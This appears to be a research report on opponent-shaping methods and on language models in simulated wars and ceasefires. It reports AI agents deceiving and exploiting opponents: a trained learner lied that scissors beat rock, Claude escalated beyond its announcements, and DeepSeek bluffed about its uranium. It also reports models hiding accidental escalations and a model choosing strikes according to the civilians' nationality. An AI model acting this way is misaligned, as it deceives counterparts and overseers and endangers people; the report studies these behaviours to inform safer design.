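Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA in a repeated prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation gave each player a score of −1 per round and mutual defection gave −2. Pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98, so they defected almost constantly. Pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06, and most learned something like tit-for-tat without being programmed to.

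A LOLA agent paired with a naive learner averaged −1.28, and the naive learner averaged −1.54. Both did better than two naive learners playing each other, but the LOLA agent gained more. Foerster and colleagues described LOLA as a way to exploit naive learners and expected that LOLA agents could be exploited in turn.

Exploitation became much worse when the agent looked further ahead. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (2022) trained an agent, M-FOS, to maximize its reward over many of its opponent's updates instead of one. Against a naive learner in the same game, M-FOS played tit-for-tat until its opponent was cooperating. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), M-FOS then switched between defection and extortion, in which an agent rewards its opponent a little for cooperating but keeps most of the gain. M-FOS received an average reward of −0.51, while the naive learner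 received −2.14, which is worse than the −2 it could have secured by always defecting.

In its basic form, LOLA also requires an agent to know its opponent's parameters. In Coins, the game where players gain by taking each other's coins, about 80% of the coins LOLA agents picked up were their own color when they knew these parameters, but this fell to about 60% when they had to estimate them from their opponent's behavior. LOLA's computation also grows with the square of the number of parameters, which rules it out for large language models.

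### Advantage Alignment

A simpler method came from Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*. It relies on a quantity called the advantage, which is how much better a side can expect to do after a period's moves than it expected before them. Call A's advantage in period *t* *a<sub>t</sub>* and B's *b<sub>t</sub>*. Ordinary training makes an action of A's more likely if *a<sub>t</sub>* is positive and less likely if it is negative. Advantage Alignment replaces *a<sub>t</sub>* with

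*a<sub>t</sub>* + βδ*b<sub>t</sub>*(δ*a*<sub>*t*−1</sub> + δ²*a*<sub>*t*−2</sub> + …),

where δ is the discount factor and β sets the strength of the extra term. The sum in parentheses measures how well things have gone for A, with recent periods counting most. If they have gone well, the extra term favors actions that help B. If they have gone badly, it favors actions that hurt B.

For example, suppose holding fire now has an advantage of −1 for A and 2 for B, with β = 1 and δ = 0.9. If A did better than expected by 1 in the previous period, the extra term is 0.9 × 2 × 0.9 = 1.62. The total is 0.62, so training makes A more likely to hold fire in that situation. If A did worse than expected by 1, the total is −2.62, and training makes A less likely to hold fire.

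Duque and colleagues proved that LOLA implicitly works in much the same way. Their agents also learned a policy close to tit-for-tat in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

They also proved that the extra term has no effect on agents already playing an equilibrium, which they present as a sign of stability. But constant fighting is also an equilibrium of the repeated game, so this training would not move two agents toward peace if they had completely settled into fighting. The method needs agents that still show some restraint.

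Having more than two sides adds another difficulty. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives a formula for several agents in which A's record is a single sum of everything that has happened to it. If B attacks A, the training signal also discourages A from helping C, which did nothing. Advantage Alignment still produced good results in a game where seven agents harvest apples that grow back only if some are left. Its best agent scored 1.63 on a scale where random play scores 0, and no other method scored above 0.94. Even so, a ceasefire among several parties would be safer with a separate record for each opponent.

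### Language models trained to reciprocate

Language models can also drift into defection, even though they have already learned from a great deal of human writing about fairness. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families with ordinary reinforcement learning, and the models became greedy in all three games studied.

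One game was the prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as the repeated game here, but the actions were labeled A and B so that the models would not recognize it. In another, Split No-Comm, two players divided hats, books and balls whose values to each player were public.

The third game, Trust-and-Split, requires communication. In each round, two players divide ten coins, and each player holds a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10, and the other values each at 1. Each player sends one message, and then both state how many coins they want. If the demands add up to more than ten, the players share the coins in proportion to their demands.

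The best joint plan is for both players to be honest about their hands and for the winner to take all ten coins. That pays 100 to one player and 0 to the other, or 50 each on average as the hands change. If both always demand all ten coins, each gets five, worth 50 to one and 5 to the other, for an average of 27.5. The naively trained agents told each other the truth about their hands but still demanded every coin, and they averaged exactly 27.5.

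Piche and colleagues then trained the model Qwen 2.5 7B with Advantage Alignment eight times, using a different random seed each time. For comparison, they trained cooperative agents by rewarding each for the sum of both players' payoffs. The table shows average payoffs per round in Trust-and-Split.

| Agent | Partner | Agent's payoff | Partner's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Naive | 27.5 | 27.5 |
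| Cooperative | Cooperative | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Cooperative | Naive | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Naive | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment | Cooperative | 44.9 | 37.1 |

The cooperative agents did best with each other but lost badly to naive ones. The Advantage Alignment agents gave up some of the gains from cooperation to protect themselves from exploitation. A greedy partner got 30.0 from them, less than the 37.1 a cooperative partner got.

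Advantage Alignment agents also took advantage of partners that never retaliated. The gap was wider in Split No-Comm, where the agent scored 134 and an unconditional cooperator scored 102.7. The cooperator still did better than the 82.5 that two greedy players get, but it received much less than an equal share.

Two of the eight training runs in Trust-and-Split ended with agents that were always greedy. The eight runs averaged 41.6, so if those two scored about 27.5, the other six averaged about 46, close to the maximum of 50. The overall average therefore describes neither group well, and a designer would have to test each trained agent before using it.

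When Piche and colleagues removed the extra term by setting β to 0, the agents became greedy in every run, and their average score in the prisoner's dilemma fell from 2.96 to 1.0. In Split No-Comm, agents trained with the term still became greedy unless they also played some of their training games against older versions of themselves.

Setting β too high caused a different failure. The extra term multiplies A's past advantages by B's current one, so it is also positive when both are negative. Agents could therefore increase it by doing badly themselves and then hurting the other side.

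#### Retaliating and returning

The trained agents learned both when to retaliate and when to stop. In one Trust-and-Split game, an opponent with the losing hand made a greedy demand. The trained agent made one too in round 7, then went back to cooperating in round 9, after the opponent had resumed cooperating. In a game of Split No-Comm, another trained agent answered one greedy round from its opponent with two of its own, then cooperated again.

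Telling an untrained model to play tit-for-tat worked in the prisoner's dilemma but did not produce robust cooperation in the two splitting games, where it is less obvious what counts as defection.

#### A new learner as a test

A fixed agent that does well against the opponents its designers thought of may still have a weakness that a new opponent could find. Piche and colleagues tested for such weaknesses by using ordinary reinforcement learning to train a fresh copy of Qwen to get as much as it could from a fixed agent.

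The first opponent was GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model that OpenAI released in 2025, running with low reasoning effort. After about 50 training steps, the learner began to exploit it in Trust-and-Split. One trick was to claim falsely that scissors beat rock and that the learner should therefore get the coins. GPT-OSS-120B accepted this, having used its reasoning for arithmetic without considering that the learner might be lying. A single run against GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, had a similar result.

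When a new learner trained against the Advantage Alignment agents, it found no such weakness and learned to cooperate, because cooperation earned the highest reward. This is the paper's strongest result for ceasefire design, since the opponent was free to search for a way to cheat. It is still weaker than a proof, because the learner was a 7-billion-parameter model, small by late 2026 standards, and a more capable one might find a deception that it missed. Likewise, GPT-OSS-120B might have caught the lie with more reasoning effort.

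The method may also be hard to reuse. Piche and colleagues tried the same settings on Olmo 3 7B, a model from another family, and all three runs broke down after about 400 steps, with the model producing malformed text. Training also requires the other side's advantages, which a real enemy would not supply. A designer can obtain them by training copies of the agent against each other, and the finished agent does not need them. But the copies will share the agent's abilities and its standard for a fair division, which a real opponent may not.

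### Shaping an opponent into defeat

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) used shaping for the opposite purpose. Its method, ShapeLLM, is closer to M-FOS than to Advantage Alignment. The experiments paired two copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. One was a naive learner that updated its policy after every 20-round episode. The other, the shaper, updated only after five episodes and kept a running count of the outcomes, so its training rewarded it for changing how the naive learner behaved later.

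Their prisoner's dilemma had the same payoffs as the repeated game, except that the payoff for defecting against a cooperator was 4 instead of 5. Two naive learners ended up with 1 each. When one player was a shaper, it averaged 3.96 and its opponent 0.10, so the opponent was cooperating almost every round while the shaper almost always defected.

The shaper reached this point in three stages. It started with a high rate of cooperation and cut it sharply, then held it steady at a level that kept the opponent cooperating, and finally reduced it slowly toward zero. It was about as successful against opponents that began by cooperating only a quarter of the time, although it had to encourage them for longer first.

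The same method could also help both sides. In the stag hunt, two naive learners averaged 1.30 each because they usually failed to hunt together. With a shaper, both averaged 3.96. In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper's reward determined whether it exploited its opponent or encouraged cooperation. When the researchers raised the shaper's own reward for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6, it led its opponent to cooperate and then kept cooperating, and the opponent got 2.86.

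#### What happens when both sides can shape

Two sides that try to exploit each other may end up cooperating. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents in the repeated prisoner's dilemma against a mixture of other learners and random fixed strategies, without telling the agents which they faced. The agents learned to work out an opponent's strategy during a game and adapt to it.

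This made the agents exploitable. When the researchers froze one and trained another against it, the second learned to extort the first. But when two extorting agents trained against each other, each made the other more cooperative. When the researchers told the agents whom they were playing, or removed the fixed strategies, the agents ended up defecting.

The exploited agent adapted only to what had happened so far in that game, and its parameters never changed. This is worrying for a ceasefire because language models also adapt to the text they are given, so freezing a model's parameters may not be enough to protect it from shaping. Weis and colleagues tested much simpler models than those in use today, so it is uncertain how strongly this applies to a language model in a long conflict.

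Keeping an agent's parameters secret offers less protection than it once did. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a trained learning rule that uses only the agent's own experience and payoffs. It had the highest average score in a tournament that included methods with access to their opponents' policies or parameters. The rule was also trained against a series of opponents built to exploit it, which is sensible preparation for any agent that will keep learning after deployment.

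### Reputation among third parties

An agent can also influence opponents through its reputation. In *The Reciprocity Gradient* (Lin, Poupart and colleagues, 2026), one agent at a time decides how much to give another, and the recipient gains more than the donor loses. The recipient then rates the donor, and future partners see the rating. An action can therefore affect an agent's reward much later, through the opinions of several other agents.

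In the harder settings, standard reinforcement learning methods learned to act the same way whatever their partner's reputation. Lin and colleagues' agent instead modeled the other agents from their public behavior, then used these models to calculate how changing its own actions or ratings would eventually affect its reward. In the main test, it earned 99% of the reward that full cooperation would have produced. When each pair met only once, this fell to 79%.

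The other agents in these tests followed fixed rules, so the method finds the best response to a community's standards without changing what anyone learns. That response was sometimes exploitative, as in a prisoner's dilemma where the agent took advantage of partners in good standing to get the highest payoff, 5.

The rating rule affects how willing agents are to accept a ceasefire. Under Stern Judging, an agent gets a bad rating for helping anyone who has a bad rating. If the companies on a shared cluster used this rule, an agent that stopped attacking a known aggressor could lose its good rating, which would discourage it from accepting a ceasefire. Under Simple Standing, a more forgiving rule, it would keep its good rating.

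### Accepting a ceasefire from a shaper

Suppose A receives a ceasefire offer from B, a shaper. A can't tell from B's early behavior whether B will keep the peace, because both M-FOS and ShapeLLM built up or maintained their opponents' cooperation before exploiting it. The offer may be worth accepting even if B later exploits A. The naive learner that played against a LOLA agent got the smaller share but still did better than it would have against another naive learner.

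As a simple safeguard, A can end the ceasefire if it does worse than it would by fighting. This would have protected the opponent in the ShapeLLM experiment, who got 0.10 when it could have secured 1. But B could still take most of the benefit of the ceasefire. If A always holds fire in the repeated game and B attacks in a fraction *f* of periods, A averages 3 − 3*f* and B averages 3 + 2*f*. B could attack in nearly two-thirds of all periods and leave A with slightly more than the 1 it gets from fighting. A therefore needs to respond to individual attacks, for example with generous tit-for-tat, well before its average falls that low.

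A should measure violations against the terms it originally accepted. If it compared each day with the day before, B could raise its share of attacks by one percentage point a day without any day looking unusual. After 30 days, A's average score would have fallen from 3 to 2.1. Training can cause the same problem, because an agent that has learned to expect attacks no longer scores worse than expected when they happen.

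Company A should also be careful about retraining its agent during the ceasefire. If B keeps the peace for a month and A's agent trains on that month's logs, the logs will contain no cases in which retaliation was useful, and the agent may become less ready to retaliate. B may also have chosen its behavior that month to influence what the agent learns. A would be safer keeping the ceasefire policy fixed and mixing old conflicts and simulated betrayals into any later training.

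After each change, the company can repeat Piche and colleagues' test by training a new learner to exploit a frozen copy of the agent. Each run against their Advantage Alignment agents took about 12 hours on a single high-end chip. If the learner gets more reward than it would under mutual restraint, the agent is not ready to accept a ceasefire on its own. The company should include learners that play many games in a row with the agent's memory intact, since a shaper may need that long to change the agent's behavior.

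## How language models behave in simulated wars

Many agents will enter a conflict without the special training described in the last two sections. They will run on general-purpose language models guided only by their instructions. To see how such models behave, researchers have put them in charge of countries in simulated wars.

In an early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), five models, including GPT-4, played national leaders who could negotiate, trade, invade or launch nuclear weapons. Another language model described the consequences. All five escalated to some degree, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones, as *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out.

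Those simulations show whether models widen a conflict. Several experiments from 2026 come closer to showing whether models can stop one, but their results depend heavily on each game's rules.

### Concessions that no model made

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for 21 games in total.

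Every turn, each side chose one of 30 actions, at the same time as the other. Eight were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender, and one of these was to cease military activities and propose a ceasefire. Another action returned all forces to their pre-crisis positions. The other 21 ranged from diplomatic protests to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital.

No model chose any of the eight concessions. The mildest action they took was the return to the starting line, which they chose 45 times, or 6.9% of the time. After a nuclear-level action, a broad category that starts with announcing that nuclear weapons are "under consideration," the opponent de-escalated in 25% of cases. After actions ranked at least as high as a tactical nuclear strike, the rate was 18% in Payne's main text and 14% (4 of 28 cases) in an appendix.

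The rules gave the models little reason to concede. The side that took the more aggressive action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions. A lead of five points won the game, and if neither side achieved that, the side with more territory at the end won. One side's gain was the other's loss, according to Payne's appendix, so no ceasefire could have benefited both sides.

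Proposing a ceasefire also ranked below returning to the starting line, so a side that proposed one while its opponent withdrew would have lost ground. The models saw descriptions of the actions but not their scores, so they may not have known this exactly. But the scenarios also discouraged backing down. In one, allies would defect from a leader who looked weak, and in another, the side that hesitated faced "total annihilation."

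A blog post, *Trigger-Happy AI?*, argues that the models were following the rules of a game that gave them no incentive to de-escalate. This is mostly right about the lack of concessions, since a competent player of this game would rarely make one. Their absence is therefore weak evidence of how the same models would treat a ceasefire worth accepting.

### Signals and accidents

Payne's models also announced an intended action each turn, but they did not have to follow it. GPT-5.2's actions came close to its announcements 75% of the time, Claude's 72% and Gemini's 50%.

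Claude was less reliable at high stakes than its average suggests. When its actions were mild, they matched its announcements 84% of the time. In the middle of the scale, where nuclear threats begin, 70% of its actions were more aggressive than announced, and at the top 60% were. An opponent that trusted Claude because of its record at low stakes would have made the same mistake as one that trusted Kramár and colleagues' Diplomacy agent after dozens of unbroken truces. In one game, Claude opened by returning its forces to the starting line. Gemini de-escalated in response, and Claude then gradually built up an advantage and won.

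Payne's appendices describe the timing of the announcements in two ways. In the more detailed description, each side saw the other's announcement only on the next turn, together with the action itself. Under that timing, a leader could not follow Osgood's recommendation to announce a halt and give the opponent time to join it.

The simulation also produced accidents. A nuclear-level action had a 5% to 15% chance of turning into one up to three steps more severe, and only the side responsible learned that this was unintended. Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games. The models could explain them in their public statements and were prompted to consider doing so, but none ever did. Their opponents took the accidents for deliberate aggression.

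Payne compares this to the human tendency to explain other people's behavior by their character instead of their circumstances. But the opponents had some grounds for suspicion. Suppose that 10% of a side's actions escalate by accident, and that it deliberately exceeds its announcement in 65% of the rest, roughly as Claude did at higher levels. Then only about 15% of its unannounced escalations are accidents. Even if a side had said that an escalation was accidental, its opponent had no log to check the claim against.

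Designers should have a separate program report accidents rather than leave this to the model's judgment. The program can send the report automatically, with evidence, as soon as an agent's action differs from its order.

Three choices in the tournament ended as all-out nuclear war, but in two of them GPT-5.2 had chosen a less severe action and an accident escalated it. A LessWrong post titled *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* objects that both games ended at that moment, so discovering that the attack was unintended could not affect play. A simulation meant to test recovery from accidents has to let play continue after them.

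### When refusal is good play

Ricci (2026), in *Age of LLM*, gave models a formal way to stop fighting. Fifteen models played 54 matches of a strategy game on a small board, where each side tried to destroy the other's base with tanks or a nuclear bomb. Building the bomb took 25 units of uranium, and neither side could see the other's stockpile.

| Proposal | Effect if accepted | Made | Accepted |
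|---|---|---|---|
| Ceasefire | No attacks for three turns | 46 | 3 |
| Peace | The match ends in a draw | 14 | 1 |
| Ultimatum | The side that accepts surrenders | 59 | 3 |

A win scored 3 points, a draw 1 and a loss 0. A side should therefore accept peace only if its chance of winning is below one in three. The two sides' chances normally add up to 1, so if both put their own chance below one in three, at least one of them is wrong. The exception is a match likely to end in mutual destruction, which scored 0 for both sides, but none of the 54 matches ended that way.

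In the prize contest, fighting destroys 20 of the 100 units, so peace leaves more to divide. In this game, a fight to the finish produces 3 points in total and peace only 2, so there is no bargaining range. Good players would also produce 13 failures out of 14.

A different flaw was that the ceasefire favored the side closest to launching the bomb, which decided 46 of the 54 matches. The game's software blocked ordinary attacks during a ceasefire, so neither side had to fear that the other would break the ceasefire with one. But either side could still launch the bomb by spending 6 extra units of uranium. Only tanks could destroy the silo that launched it, so a ceasefire also protected the silo for three turns. Neither side could see how close the other was to launching, so an offer of a ceasefire was a reason to worry.

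Ricci suggests that the models detected this danger. The acceptance rate can't confirm that, because a model that refused every proposal without evaluating it would have had almost the same rate.

The only peace agreement resulted from a bluff. DeepSeek V4 Pro told GLM 5.2 that it had a working silo and 25 units of uranium, enough for a bomb, and demanded a draw. It actually had 24 units. GLM 5.2 had 11 and accepted, which was sensible because a draw gave it 1 point and it would probably have scored 0 otherwise. DeepSeek's demand was odd, because it settled for 1 point when it was one unit short of a bomb that would probably have won it 3.

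The tone of a model's messages did not show whether it was winning. Near the end of matches decided by bombs or tanks, 28% of losers' messages and 27% of winners' messages contained threats or boasts. Models also tended not to mention their most important preparations. They mentioned anything nuclear in only 14% of the turns in which they built a silo, but announced new tanks in 41% of the turns in which they built them.

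The instructions may also have discouraged peace. Each model was told that it was a general whose goal was to destroy the enemy base. While Ricci was collecting the data, the instructions also included advice to push tanks into enemy territory. Ricci thinks this advice did not affect the findings on diplomacy, but an instruction to attack could plausibly make a model less likely to stop fighting.

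### Restraint before the first attack

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) used a much simpler game. In each period, two agents chose to attack or do nothing, and the prompt ranked the outcomes in the same order as the repeated game in this report. The first attack ended the game, so no agent could retaliate, offer a ceasefire or return to peace. The experiment therefore tests only whether models refrain from starting a war.

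Four models played 20 games against copies of themselves in each of four versions of a game. One version added a third agent, one let the agents send public messages, and one lasted exactly ten periods, which the agents knew in advance. In the other three versions, the agents did not know when the game would end.

| Version | GPT-5 | Gemini | GPT-5 Mini | Claude Sonnet | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
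| Baseline | 95% | 90% | 75% | 0% | 65% |
| Third agent | 100% | 100% | 95% | 30% | 81.3% |
| Messages | 90% | 50% | 30% | 0% | 42.5% |
| Known end | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

*Share of games that ended in war.*

Some of the difference between models may arise because the prompt was unclear about whether payoffs add up across periods. If only the final outcome counts, attacking is always better. If payoffs add up as in the repeated game, ten periods of peace are worth 30, and a surprise attack in the first period is worth only 5. Each model's choice was reasonable under its own reading of the rules. GPT-5 justified attacking as a way to avoid the worst payoff, as if a single period were at stake, while Sonnet wrote about giving up "an ongoing stream of second-best outcomes."

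Chupilkin credits signaling and reciprocity for the drop from 65% to 42.5% in the share of games ending in war, but the whole drop came before any agent had read a message. Agents could read each other's messages only from the second period on. War broke out in the first period in 51 of the 80 baseline games and in 33 of the 80 games with messages. After that, one of the 29 remaining baseline games ended in war, as did one of the 47 remaining games with messages. Knowing that a channel existed, or having to write something that the other side would read, seems to have made the models more peaceful, which is different from being persuaded by an offer.

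In one message, a GPT-5 agent promised never to attack without first announcing "ATTACK NEXT ROUND." Such a warning would let the other side attack in the same period, so that side would avoid the worst outcome and have much less reason to strike first.

### Retaliating and making up

The clearest case of a language model returning to cooperation comes from an economic game. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026), two agents based on Gemini Pro chose how much to produce in a shared market. Each agent earned its own output multiplied by 15 minus the total output, so more output from either one lowered the profit per unit for both. If each maximized only its own profit, both would produce 5 and earn 25. If both cut back to 3.75, each would earn about 28.

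Both agents started with an output of 5. In the second round, one cut its output to 4, which lowered its own profit by 1 and raised its rival's by 5. The rival cut its output a round later, and by the fifth round both were producing 3.75. They reached a truce through small unilateral steps, much as Osgood proposed, but without announcing them.

The researchers then tested how the model would respond to a betrayal. They took control of one side and raised its output to 5.625, the most profitable level against a partner that produces 3.75. The model retaliated by raising its output to 5. When the controlled side cut its output to 2.5, the model went back to 3.75.

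By the game's formula, the controlled side gained about 3.5 from the betrayal, but its gesture of producing only 2.5 left it at least 6 worse off than normal cooperation would have. The model therefore forgave an opponent that had given up more than it gained. The test does not show whether the model would have forgiven an opponent that simply went back to producing 3.75.

It is also a single demonstration, and the instructions may have helped. In the paper's other game, the prompt told the agent to signal cooperation, match a cooperative opponent and punish exploitation. The prompt printed for the market game does not include these instructions, but Yao and colleagues do not make clear which instructions the agent had during the betrayal test.

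Cooperation also failed when there were more than two agents and each saw only the total output. The total was in principle enough for them to calculate their profits, but they could not tell from it who was cooperating. Several parties to a ceasefire would have the same problem if their log recorded damage but not who caused it.

### What a known ending does

In Chupilkin's game, telling the agents there would be ten periods led to war in every game, even for Claude Sonnet, which had never attacked in the baseline. The models often explained this by backward induction, which means working out the last move first and reasoning back to the present.

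The repeated game's payoffs show why both sides would attack early, if payoffs are summed across periods and the first attack ends the game. In period 10 there are no later payoffs to lose, so both sides attack and get 1 each. A side that expects this can get 4 by holding fire in period 9 (3 then and 1 in period 10), but it gets 5 by attacking a peaceful opponent in period 9. Both therefore attack in period 9. The same comparison then applies to period 8, and so on back to period 1. War began in period 1 in 60 of the 80 games.

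Each step is valid, but the two sides end up with only 1 each, when nine periods of restraint would have given each of them 27 before the final period began. The argument also depends on each side being confident that the other will reason the same way. Yao and colleagues' agents also knew when their game would end, but they cooperated until the last two rounds. One agent began to overproduce in round 9, and play was purely selfish in the final round.

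Deadlines also changed GPT-5.2's behavior in Payne's tournament. Nine games had no deadline except a 40-turn limit. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and the side with more territory at the deadline won.

| GPT-5.2 | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Record against other models | 0 wins, 4 losses | 6 wins, 2 losses |
| Median of its most aggressive action per game (scale up to 1,000) | 175 | 900 |
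| Games with an action at or above a tactical nuclear strike | 17% | 100% |

On Payne's scale, 175 means moving tactical nuclear weapons forward, and 900 lies between threatening to destroy cities and issuing a final warning. In one winner-take-all game, GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn. It noted the danger of using nuclear weapons but wrote that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat." It then used a nuclear weapon and won.

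The change in behavior is more convincing than the change in results. With so few games, chance alone would produce a split in wins and losses at least this uneven about 6% of the time. The scenarios in the deadline games were also more frightening, including one in which defeat meant the destruction of the regime and one in which the enemy was about to launch a nuclear strike. Payne acknowledges that the effects of the deadlines cannot be fully separated from those of the scenarios. The scoring may also have encouraged gambling, as other pass-or-fail rewards do, because a side that was behind at the deadline lost everything regardless of how it had played.

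This is a reason not to give a ceasefire a fixed end time. B-7's 24-hour offer would have given each side a reason to attack in the last minute, and therefore also in the minute before that. A ceasefire that runs until one side gives notice avoids this, but the problem returns once notice is given, so any deposits should stay locked for some time after the ceasefire ends.

### The models or the rules

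Models behave differently under identical rules. In Chupilkin's baseline game, GPT-5 went to war in 95% of games and Claude Sonnet in none. In Payne's tournament, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signaling, even though one was slowly losing territory. Two copies of Claude finished their game in seven turns, after one threatened to destroy the other's cities.

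But the two experiments rank the models in opposite orders. Claude was the most peaceful model in Chupilkin's game and among the most aggressive in Payne's. OpenAI's full-size model was the most warlike in Chupilkin's game and, at least when there was no deadline, the most restrained in Payne's. The experiments did not use all the same model versions, which may explain part of the reversal. Even so, a designer could not learn from either experiment which model to trust with a ceasefire in a different setting.

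*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites earlier work in which rewording a crisis prompt, or just running it again, changed the models' decisions. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports promising first results from two simple interventions that require little expertise, though only with one small model that had no safety training.

This problem persists in at least one newer model. *I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (Fitoussi, 2026) describes an informal test in which a leader could save 1,000 civilians by ordering a strike that would kill 1,000 on the enemy's side. Claude Sonnet 5.5 ordered the strike in 26 of 32 runs when the enemy civilians were Russian and in none of 32 when they were American. Claude Opus 5.5 did not show the same pattern. Each run was a single decision about a strike, so the results are not direct evidence about ceasefires,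 but they are a good reason to keep real countries out of any ceasefire test.

Some of the escalation may come from how the game is adjudicated rather than from the players. If a language model decides what happens after each move, as in Rivera and colleagues' simulations, it can turn an ambiguous action into a crisis. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, lists this "escalation-through-adjudication" among the ways such war games fail. Payne, Ricci and Chupilkin avoided it by using fixed rules. League and Dawson (2026) ran their own war game between two nuclear-armed AI players, and in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* they answer the title's question with "We Don't Know."

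The scoring is the best explanation so far for why models refused to stop fighting. Payne's and Ricci's games both rewarded players for rejecting peace, and the models rejected it. When the rules rewarded cooperation, as in Yao and colleagues' market, models often cooperated. Tewolde and colleagues' models likewise cooperated far more once they could sign enforceable contracts. Some models may still tend to reject peace regardless of the scoring, but the war games could not have detected this, because a model that responded sensibly to the scoring would also have rejected peace.

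The samples are also too small to give a reliable rate. One acceptance in 14 peace offers is consistent with a true rate anywhere from below 1% to about a third. That range assumes the offers are independent, but several may have come from the same match.

### An experiment that could tell them apart

Ricci's game is a good starting point because it already has a ceasefire and a known acceptance rate. A new version would need two changes in every match. Ceasefires should last until someone breaks them, and the software should allow violations, so that accepting a ceasefire carries a risk. Matches should also end at random, with a 10% chance each turn after turn 20, so that the last turn is unpredictable. If a ceasefire is in force when the match ends, both sides get the score for a draw. Otherwise, the side with more buildings left wins.

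The researchers would then vary four things independently:

- **The payoff for peace.** A draw scores 1, 1.5 or 2 points.
- **Coverage.** The ceasefire bans only ordinary attacks, or it also bans launching the bomb and mining uranium.
- **Verification.** Each side knows only what its own units can see, or a neutral log reports every violation to both.
- **Instructions.** The prompt describes a general who must destroy the enemy base, or it neutrally asks the model to score as many points as possible.

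The payoff for peace determines when a good player should accept a lasting ceasefire, assuming both sides would honor it and mutual destruction is unlikely.

| Score for a draw | Combined score from peace | Combined score from fighting | Accept if the chance of winning is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 1/3 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 3 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 2/3 |

Two well-informed sides can both gain by stopping only in the last row. If each has an even chance of winning, both should refuse a ceasefire when a draw scores 1 and accept one when a draw scores 2.

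These choices produce 24 versions of the game, so a model playing 20 matches of each would play 480 in total. Every comparison between two instructions, two kinds of coverage or two kinds of verification would have 240 matches in each group. About 100 per group are enough to detect a change in the acceptance rate from 40% to 60% four times out of five. The researchers should count only the first offer in each match, because its outcome affects later offers. GPT-5.5 cost Ricci $1.45 per copy per match, so 480 matches between two copies would cost about $1,400.

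The pattern of acceptances would then favor one explanation over the others.

| If models refuse mainly because of | Acceptance should rise when |
|---|---|
| The scoring | A draw scores 2 instead of 1 |
| The loophole for the bomb | The ceasefire covers launches and mining |
| Distrust | A neutral log reports violations |
| The role in the prompt | The instructions are neutral |
| A disposition to refuse | None of these changes, or only slightly |

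Several causes may work together. For example, coverage may make no difference when a draw scores 1, because peace is not worth accepting at that score anyway. The researchers should also compare combinations of causes, and run more matches in the versions where the theory predicts the sharpest change.

A model that accepted every ceasefire would have a high acceptance rate, so that rate alone would not show that a model handles ceasefires well. Some of the opponents should be scripts that offer a ceasefire and then break it, in some cases after keeping it for many turns. Others should violate it once by accident. The researchers could then measure whether the model keeps its own promises, whether it reports its own accidental violations, and how long it takes to return to peace after an opponent's accidental violation.

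A model might also refuse a good offer because it overestimates its chance of winning. To check this, researchers can save the position whenever an offer arrives and play it out 100 times without a ceasefire. The share it wins estimates the model's real chance of winning to within about 10 percentage points. Researchers can also show the model the same position under different instructions, much as *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) keeps a nine-round history fixed and changes only the language of the prompt. Or they can tell the model its estimated chance of winning to see whether its answer changes.

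If the model accepts, better forecasts may solve the problem. The model itself is the cause if it still refuses when a draw scores 2, the ceasefire covers the bomb, the log is reliable and its chance of winning is well below two-thirds. A designer could still use that model to read offers and estimate probabilities, but a separate program should decide whether to accept.
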